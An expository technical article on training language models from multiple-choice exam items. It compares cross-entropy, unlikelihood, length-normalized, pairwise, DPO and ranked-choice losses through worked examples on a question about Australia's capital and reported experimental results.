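# Supervised preference learning from multiple-choice data: aligning a language model with preferred facts without reinforcement learning

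## Multiple-choice questions as training data for a language model

Supervised preference learning from multiple-choice data trains a language model to favour particular answers to factual questions. It uses exam items, each consisting of a question, one option that the examiner marks correct (the key) and several that the examiner marks wrong (the distractors). In each item, the key is preferred to every distractor. A trainer can convert that preference into a loss, a number that is large when the model's probabilities are far from the desired ones and that training then reduces. The better-known way to train a model on preferences is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Multiple-choice items already contain good and bad answers, so a trainer can do without reinforcement learning.

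The preferred fact is the statement that the trainer wants the model to give in answer to a question. The trainer usually wants it because it is true, but the method works the same way on a statement that someone has stipulated.

### Probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write as

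$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The same rule gives the probability of an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$, usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that the model's vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". If "Can" has probability 0.4 after the question, and "berra" has probability 0.95 after "Can", then "Canberra" has probability 0.38. If "Sydney" is a single token with probability 0.45, the model will output Sydney more often than Canberra, even though the right answer is clearly in there somewhere. (These are made-up figures, and they return below.)

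Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produces George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a list of dates. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of that model, also names Bush but stops after giving the dates of his two terms.

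The simplest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target texts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of post-training methods, states the objective in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

For each prompt and target in the dataset $D$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and training lowers the average loss. With "Canberra" at a probability of 0.38, the loss on that example is 0.97; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers the combined probability of the other answers. But the loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of "Sydney".

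### The three steps of RLHF and their cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) explicitly uses the worse answers. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT.

They began with SFT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the resulting dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. In the second step the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, for 33,000 prompts, seeing between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a network $r$ that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Its loss on one pair is

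$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model wrote answers to prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the goal is

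$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

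Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for SFT of their largest model, and 60 for reinforcement learning, about twelve times as much as SFT. *Unlocking the Critic*, a paper of September 2026, breaks down the time taken by a PPO run on eight A100 processors. A median step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generating answers, 160 for updating the policy, and 151 for updating the critic, an auxiliary network that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. By these figures, SFT on the same amount of ready-made text would need little more than the 160 seconds spent updating the policy.

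The computation RLHF requires is arguably a smaller problem than its complexity, its instability and its need for human judgments. It involves several networks that have to work together, and Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable. The human judgments are slow to collect and noisy (Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time), and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000. Rafailov and colleagues cite RLHF's complexity, its instability and the need to sample from the model during training as reasons to replace it. Their replacement, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a supervised loss on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

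According to Lambert, many early papers claimed to approximate RLHF with a little SFT, but later work repeatedly found that RLHF "and related methods" were hard to do without. He counts DPO among the related methods, so this is evidence against relying on SFT on good answers alone, but much weaker evidence against supervised losses that also use the bad answers.

### One item, several training sets

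The question about Australia's capital could have four options: (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Ottawa. Canberra is the correct answer. Sydney, the country's largest city and a common wrong answer, is the tempting distractor. Melbourne is plausible, and was the seat of the federal parliament until 1927. Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and few people or models would suggest it unprompted.

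A trainer can feed this item to a model in several forms. The first choice is how many answers the loss uses at once. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods along these lines, into those that use single answers, pairs and whole lists. The second choice is whether the model should output the words of the answer (a text target) or only its label (a letter target).

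| Form | Text target | Letter target |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | "Canberra" | "B" |
| Three preference pairs | Canberra over Sydney; Canberra over Melbourne; Canberra over Ottawa | B over A; B over C; B over D |
| One ranked set | Canberra first; Sydney, Melbourne and Ottawa tied below | B first; A, C and D tied below |

A letter target requires the four options in the prompt, because "B" means nothing without them, whereas a text target can be used with or without them. Training on a letter target raises the probability of the token "B", while the word "Canberra" occurs only in the prompt, where no loss is applied. If the options are shuffled, the correct output can change to "A" or "D". The model therefore has to connect each label to its content before it can use what it knows about Australia. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models often fail to make this connection well,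 even after SFT on multiple-choice questions. The models show selection bias, a tendency to pick an option for its label or position regardless of its content.

The examiner ranks Canberra above the other three options but doesn't rank those three against each other, so they are tied in the ranked set. The four options therefore give three pairs, whereas a full ranking of four by OpenAI's contractors gave six. A trainer who wants Melbourne to rank above Ottawa needs another source for that judgment.

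Multiple-choice data also differs from RLHF data in who wrote the wrong answers. RLHF mostly compares text from the model itself or a closely related model. Gao and colleagues call data on-policy if the model being trained produces it during training, and off-policy otherwise. The distractors written for multiple-choice questions are therefore off-policy. If the model gives Ottawa a probability of one in a million, a pair that teaches it to prefer Canberra over Ottawa corrects a mistake it would almost never make.

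Researchers already build preference pairs from answer options. *LookAlike*, a 2025 paper on mathematics questions, describes a baseline trained with DPO, in which one option is the chosen response and the others are the rejected responses. The task is to write good distractors for a given student error, so the chosen option is itself a wrong answer to the question. The baseline is therefore evidence that converting answer options into preference pairs is practical, but it provides little evidence about whether this teaches a model facts. *LookAlike* also notes that the number of written options limits the number of rejected responses, so it generates synthetic ones to add more.

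Exam items are plentiful. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists 99,842 training items for MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. That is three times the number of prompts in OpenAI's comparison data, and the items come with answer keys. But exam items cover only a small part of what people use models for. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of use by OpenAI's customers. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Both models also did slightly worse than OpenAI's SFT model, which was likewise trained without reinforcement learning, so the choice of data accounts for at least part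 of their gap with InstructGPT. Multiple-choice training is useful for getting facts right, but it is unlikely to produce a good general assistant.

### Two senses of "preferred fact"

Trainers use the same kind of data for two rather different jobs.

In the first, the model has already learned the fact but does not reliably state it. For example, the made-up model above gives Canberra a probability of 0.38, just below Sydney's, so training only has to raise Canberra above Sydney. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar case to motivate preference learning. They argue that a model should have a record of a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. On this view, preference learning selects from what the model already learned in pretraining.

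In the second case, the model has not learned the fact, or has learned something that contradicts it. For example, a trainer might mark Melbourne as the key because the model will run a game set in a world where the capital never moved, or a real country might move its capital after the model's pretraining data ends. The item looks the same as before and every loss applies unchanged, but training now has to create an association, sometimes against a strong existing one. This may have side effects. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that training a model on new or unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination, the output of false statements as if they were facts. They studied the usual alignment process, not multiple-choice items, so their finding applies here only by analogy.

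A trainer cannot tell from the training data alone which sense applies, because that depends on the model. One way to find out is to ask the model the bare question, say, a hundred times before training. If it answers Canberra 38 times, the first sense applies. If it never does, the second probably applies, although the model might still give that answer to a different wording. One Canberra in a hundred answers is hard to classify, and I do not expect a sharp boundary, but the distinction still matters because an experiment on facts of the first kind is weak evidence about facts of the second.

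### Three ways to test the result

After training, a tester can check for the preferred fact in three ways.

The first is letter choice, in which the prompt contains the question and the lettered options, and the model outputs a label. In the older version, the tester compares the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "D". In the newer version, which Lambert illustrates with a prompt for MMLU, the model writes out some reasoning and then ends with a fixed sentence containing the letter.

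The second is to compare the probabilities of the option texts. The prompt contains only the question, and the tester computes the probability of each of "Sydney", "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Ottawa" as a continuation. Longer options tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Lee and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. This can change which option wins. In the made-up example, Sydney beats Canberra by 0.45 to 0.38 before the correction. Canberra has two tokens, so its log-probability of −0.97 becomes −0.48 per token, which is higher than the −0.80 for Sydney, which has one token.

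Lee and colleagues ran both tests on 22 models without further training. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with option texts. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the order reversed, with averages of 34.4% for letters and 70.8% for option texts. Part of the MMLU gap arises because questions of the form "Which of the following…" make little sense with the options hidden. But gaps this large mean that a score from one format is a poor substitute for a score from another.

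The third format is free-form generation, in which the model is given only the question and has to write out an answer. This is the closest to ordinary use and the hardest to grade, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "the city of Canberra, in the ACT" are all correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to check whether the response matches the answer key. On a set of mathematics problems whose answers software can verify, even a small matching model of 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the verified grades (0.97 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement).

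A model that chooses the right letter may not give the right answer in free form. In Chandak and colleagues' formal account, a free-form response succeeds if it falls anywhere in the set of correct answers, but the model has to find it among all possible texts. In multiple choice, the prompt already contains the correct answer, and the model only has to separate it from a few wrong ones. They show one question on which DeepSeek v3 picks the right option but answers incorrectly when the options are removed, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

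Chandak and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions with two options per question, it reached 83%. The Australian item can also be narrowed down without the question: three of its options are Australian cities, so Ottawa can be ruled out as the odd one out. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that sees the question does not necessarily use such shortcuts. The risk is still greater in training than in testing, because fine-tuning on thousands of items with the same regularity gives the model many chances to learn it.

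Comparing option texts removes the options from the prompt, but it still ranks only four candidates. Suppose that after training, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, "Sydney" 0.004 and the other two options less. The item counts as correct because Canberra is five times as likely as Sydney, the next most likely option. But in free-form generation, about 97% of the probability is on texts outside the list. If most of those are wrong or evasive, a user who asks for the capital of Australia will rarely get the right answer.

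## How choices and rankings become supervised losses

A loss for training on preferences needs a score for each answer and a rule for comparing the scores. The score is nearly always some version of the answer's log-probability. The rule may use the score of the correct answer alone, the scores of the correct answer and one distractor at a time, or the scores of all the options at once. Many losses with different names are combinations of these choices.

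To show the differences with the Australian item, suppose that a model, given only the question, answers Sydney with a probability of 0.50, Canberra with 0.30, Melbourne with 0.15 and Ottawa with 0.05. These figures, again made up, add up to one, so this model never gives any other answer. For simplicity, each name counts as a single token unless stated otherwise.

### Cross-entropy on the key

The SFT loss, also known as cross-entropy, uses the key alone:

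$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y^{+}$ the key. With Canberra at 0.30, the loss is 1.204. If Sydney and Ottawa swapped probabilities, so that the model mostly answered Ottawa, the loss would still be 1.204.

Training on this loss still lowers the probabilities of the distractors in the example, some more than others. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a raw output (a logit) for each token and divides by the total. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, so it is 0.50 for Sydney and only 0.05 for Ottawa. Pushing Sydney down harder is sensible because it is the model's most common mistake. But this depends on the names competing for the same position in the text. If the vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", one of the loss's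 two terms is for the token after "Can", where Sydney is not a competitor. When the answers are whole sentences, most of the loss's terms are for positions like this, where the distractors don't compete.

### The two extra losses in T-Few

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) developed T-Few, a recipe for adapting a model to a new task from a few dozen labelled examples. They started from T0, a model already fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks, and tested the adapted model by comparing the log-probabilities of the option texts. Cross-entropy on the correct option directly controls only that option's log-probability, so they added two losses that cover the incorrect options.

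The unlikelihood loss penalizes the tokens of the distractors:

$$L_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}\log\left(1-\pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)}_t \mid x, y^{(n)}_{<t}\big)\right)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}T_n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of distractors, $y^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th of them, $T_n$ is its length in tokens, and $y^{(n)}_t$ is its token at position $t$. Each term grows without limit as the probability of a wrong token approaches one. Sydney contributes 0.693, Melbourne 0.163 and Ottawa 0.051, which average to 0.302. The sum covers every token of a distractor, including any it shares with the key. If all four options were sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", the unlikelihood loss would lower the probability of those words while cross-entropy raised it.

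The length-normalized loss compares all the options at once. Its score is the average log-probability per token,

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the length of answer $y$, and the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\log\frac{\exp s(x,y^{+})}{\exp s(x,y^{+}) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp s(x,y^{(n)})}$$

The fraction is the key's share of the total over the listed options. With one token per name, Canberra's share is 0.30 and the loss is 1.204, the same as cross-entropy. If Canberra took two tokens, dividing its log-probability of −1.204 by two would give −0.602 per token, which would raise its share to 0.44 and lower the loss to 0.823.

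The length-normalized loss also stops matching cross-entropy once the model gives some probability to answers outside the list. If all four probabilities are divided by ten, leaving 90% for other texts, cross-entropy rises to 3.507, but the length-normalized loss stays at 1.204 because Canberra's share of the list has not changed. A trainer who wants the model to produce "Canberra" unprompted therefore has good reason to keep the cross-entropy term. T-Few keeps it in a plain sum of all three losses, which Liu and colleagues chose to avoid having weights to tune.

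Their ablation first fine-tuned all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter T0 on nine collections of tasks, with 20 to 70 training examples each. Average accuracy was 60.7% with cross-entropy alone and 63.3% with all three losses. The main text gives 62.7% for length normalization without unlikelihood. The appendix lists that figure for unlikelihood alone and 63.25% for length normalization alone, and averaging the results on the individual datasets confirms the appendix. On those figures, adding unlikelihood to the length-normalized loss improves accuracy by almost nothing. Unlikelihood helped slightly more when they trained only a small set of added parameters, as T-Few normally does. Each loss alone gave about 64%, and the two together gave 64.6%. Results on a single dataset often varied by several points between training samples and prompts, so I would not rank the two losses on this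 evidence.

On the 11-billion-parameter T0, removing both extra losses from the full recipe cut accuracy from 72.4% to 68.3%. The full recipe also pre-trains the added parameters on T0's own mixture of tasks. Without that step, the losses raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 69.7% to 70.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from HellaSwag, where the losses raised accuracy from 52.7% to 64.5%. HellaSwag's options are continuations of a scene rather than short labels, so length normalization could plausibly help there.

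All these scores come from ranking the options, which is what the extra losses train the model to do. Liu and colleagues left text-generation tasks to future work, so the ablation gives no evidence that the losses improve free-form answers. The extra losses also take more compute, because the model must process every option instead of just the correct one. On a task with 77 possible labels, Liu and colleagues turned off the unlikelihood loss because of memory problems.

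### Pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The T-Few losses were built around a test. Pairwise losses instead come from a statistical model of how people choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater who compares answers $a$ and $b$ prefers $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)$$

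Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,a)}$ gives the second form, which uses the logistic function $\sigma$. If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, the rater chooses it 95% of the time.

Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair, this gives the loss that OpenAI used to train the reward model for InstructGPT, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

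A trainer can skip the reward model by applying this loss directly to the policy, with $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in place of the reward. Exponentiating a log-probability returns the probability, so Canberra beats Sydney with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375, and the loss on that pair is 0.981. The loss is 0.405 against Melbourne and 0.154 against Ottawa. The gradient with respect to the difference in log-probabilities has magnitude one minus the probability that Canberra wins the pair, so it is again largest for the most probable wrong answer, at 0.625 for Sydney compared with 0.143 for Ottawa.

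This loss has two weaknesses. Long answers tend to have low log-probabilities, so a long key starts at a disadvantage against a short distractor. The loss also doesn't keep the model close to where it started, as RLHF does with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO addresses both weaknesses by scoring each answer relative to the reference model.

### Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective

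Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as RLHF. For a single question $x$, it is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sums run over every possible answer $y$. The first is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

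**The closed-form optimum.** Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, produces one:

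$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The goal then equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^{*}$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy affects only the divergence, which is smallest when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimum.

Suppose Canberra has a reward of 1, the other answers have a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Canberra's starting probability of 0.30 is multiplied by $e^{2}$, or 7.39, which gives 2.217. The other three keep their combined 0.70, so $Z$ is 2.917. Dividing by $Z$ gives Canberra 0.760, Sydney 0.171, Melbourne 0.051 and Ottawa 0.017. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, Canberra's probability is only 0.538. In both cases Sydney remains ten times as likely as Ottawa, because the optimum changes the ratio of two answers' probabilities only when their rewards differ.

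This formula alone does not make RLHF unnecessary, because it requires a known reward and the value of $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every text the model could write. That sum has too many terms to compute outside a toy example.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratio term is 0.465 for Canberra and −0.535 for Sydney, and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.535. Adding $\beta\log Z$ to each log-ratio term recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

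**The cancelling normalizer.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same question, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. Canberra's advantage over Sydney is 0.465 − (−0.535) = 1, with no need to know $Z$. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the optimum and applying maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

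$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio term for the policy in training, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They also show that leaving out $Z$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, because $Z$ shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Adding five points to every answer about Australia's capital, for example, would have no effect on either. Under mild assumptions, any reward function can be shifted in this way, prompt by prompt, to match the implicit reward of some policy.

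### What DPO does with the Australian item

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The loss on each of the three pairs is therefore $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. It would be the same even if the model already answered Canberra 99% of the time.

DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. At the start of training, the weight is 0.5 for every pair, so DPO gives Ottawa, which the model rarely generates, the same weight as Sydney, which it generates half the time. The logistic loss on plain log-probabilities instead gives Sydney more than four times the weight of Ottawa.

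Suppose training then moves the model to Canberra 0.55, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 and Ottawa 0.05. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.639 against Sydney and 0.663 against Ottawa. Ottawa is the least likely answer, but its pair now has the higher loss because Ottawa's probability has not moved from the reference value. The DPO loss measures change since the start of training, so it is a poor indication of which answer the model currently prefers. The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while Canberra's own probability falls too, an effect called likelihood displacement.

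In the original DPO procedure, the reference model writes both answers in a pair, but in exam items an examiner writes the distractors. When the model that produced existing preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. For multiple-choice data, this means SFT on the keys followed by DPO on the pairs.

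### Rankings and the Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best answer from the full set, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on. For a ranking of $K$ answers, with $y_1$ the best, the probability is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}$$

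With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rewards are log-probabilities, the ranking Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Ottawa has probability 0.30 × 0.714 × 0.75 = 0.161, and its negative logarithm is 1.828.

An answer key supplies only the first of those choices, because it leaves the distractors tied. The listwise loss on the Australian item is therefore 1.204, the negative logarithm of Canberra's share of the four options' total probability. The logistic losses for the three pairs of Canberra and a distractor add up to 1.540. Writing $p^{+}$ for the key's probability and $p_n$ for a distractor's, the listwise loss is $\log(1+\sum_n p_n/p^{+})$ and the pairwise total is $\sum_n\log(1+p_n/p^{+})$. The pairwise total is never smaller than the listwise loss, and it puts relatively more weight on unlikely distractors.

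Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which Song, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this series of choices to the policy. It uses the average log-probability per token as the score and adds an SFT term for the top answer. An exam item has a single key and tied distractors, so only the first choice remains, and its loss is identical to the length-normalized loss in T-Few. PRO is then essentially T-Few without unlikelihood, apart from the weight on the SFT term. The two methods differ more when raters supply full rankings, because PRO then also trains the model on the order of the worse answers.

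### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) generalize DPO's derivation to other models of choice. Economists and marketing researchers have many formulas for the probability that a person picks a given item from a set. If such a formula depends only on the items' rewards and is tractable to fit, substituting DPO's implicit rewards and taking the negative logarithm of the observed choice's probability gives a training loss. Tang and Feng call this framework Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), of which DPO is the special case for pairs under the Bradley–Terry model.

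They test two models of choice. The multinomial logit model, which dates from 1972, gives a softmax over the set $S$ of candidate answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{MNL}}=-\log\frac{\exp\hat r(x,y^{+})}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp\hat r(x,y)}$$

At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so Canberra's share is one quarter and the loss is 1.386. The ranking version follows Plackett–Luce but can stop after the top few answers.

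The other model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the answers. An answer's probability of being picked shrinks by a factor $\phi(x)$, between 0 and 1, for every answer in the set that ranks above it. For a single best choice, the training loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RMJ}}=-\log\phi(x)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^{(n)})-\hat r(x,y^{+})\big)$$

In its exact form, the sum counts the distractors whose implicit reward exceeds the key's. This count provides no useful gradient for training, so Tang and Feng replace each step function in it with the smooth function $\sigma$. The factor $-\log\phi(x)$, which they estimate from an entropy measure, gives more weight to questions with consistent preferences.

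This loss gives the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are close and progressively less as the rejected answer gets far ahead, whereas DPO's weight keeps rising towards one. Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order makes the method more robust to noisy feedback. Reliable answer keys have less noise, so this robustness matters less, and giving little weight to items that the model gets badly wrong could be a disadvantage.

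The table shows how several losses divide their initial push among the distractors. The push is the derivative of the loss with respect to each distractor's score. The score is the log-probability in the first three rows and the implicit reward in the last two.

| Loss on the Australian item | Starting value | Sydney | Melbourne | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.302 | 81% | 14% | 4% |
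| One softmax over log-probabilities | 1.204 | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Three logistic pairs on log-probabilities | 1.540 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Three DPO pairs | 2.079 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One softmax over implicit rewards | 1.386 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The percentages matter more than the starting values, which are not comparable as measures of quality because the losses have different scales. Losses on log-probabilities concentrate on the mistakes the model already makes, while losses relative to a reference model initially treat every distractor the same.

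### Results for RCPO

For their main experiment, Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They generated several responses to each prompt in the public UltraFeedback collection and ranked the responses with an existing reward model. They compared the trained models on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and measures how often the judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4-Turbo, with and without an adjustment for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and compares the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4.

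| Training loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs from a top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit, best answer only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best answer only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

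The best variant beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate but by only 0.7 points after adjusting for length, so much of the raw gain seems to come from longer responses. SimPO, an earlier method that applies a pairwise loss to log-probabilities per token, has the highest adjusted score, at 44.2%. The advantage also varies with the base model. On Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO beats the best variant on the adjusted win rate (58.0% against 55.6%), and on Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO beats it on Arena-Hard (19.3% against 16.9%).

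DPO on all pairs and multinomial logit on the top two use the same rankings, so they give the most useful comparison for multiple-choice training. Multinomial logit, which keeps each set together, scored 9.2 points higher on the raw AlpacaEval win rate, 7.1 higher after the length adjustment and 6.2 higher on Arena-Hard. This is decent evidence that splitting a set into pairs can lose some of its information.

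Adding more rejected answers helped less. With only the best answer marked, going from two candidates to five raised Mallows-RMJ's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 51.2%, but left the other two scores about the same and lengthened training from 2.3 to 3.5 hours. An exam item has this format, since its key marks one best answer.

None of these benchmarks isolates factual accuracy. The candidates were also full responses from a language model, whereas exam items use short distractors written by an examiner, so the gains on exam items may not be the same size.

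### Which parts of RLHF the losses remove

Training with cross-entropy on the key is the first step of RLHF, without the reward modeling and reinforcement learning that follow. T-Few and PRO also omit those two steps, but their supervised losses include the rejected answers. The logistic loss on log-probabilities is the loss that RLHF uses in its second step to train the reward model, applied to the policy instead.

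DPO keeps a fine-tuned model from the first step as its reference and merges the other two steps, because the policy's own log-ratios serve as the reward. RCPO does the same with larger choice sets. These losses don't use a reward model in training, but one may still be used to prepare the data, as in Tang and Feng's experiment. With exam items, the answer key supplies the judgment, so neither stage needs a reward model.

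Some authors still call DPO offline reinforcement learning. It is offline because it trains on a fixed dataset without collecting new data. "Reinforcement learning" refers to its goal, which is to find the policy that would maximize reward under a KL penalty.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give the name a firmer theoretical basis. The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. They instead treat each token as an action, taken in a state that consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model's logits always form the optimal Q-function for some reward, and that DPO training adjusts the logits to fit a reward that explains the recorded preferences. When they add up the rewards along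 each answer, the value of the starting state appears in both totals and cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

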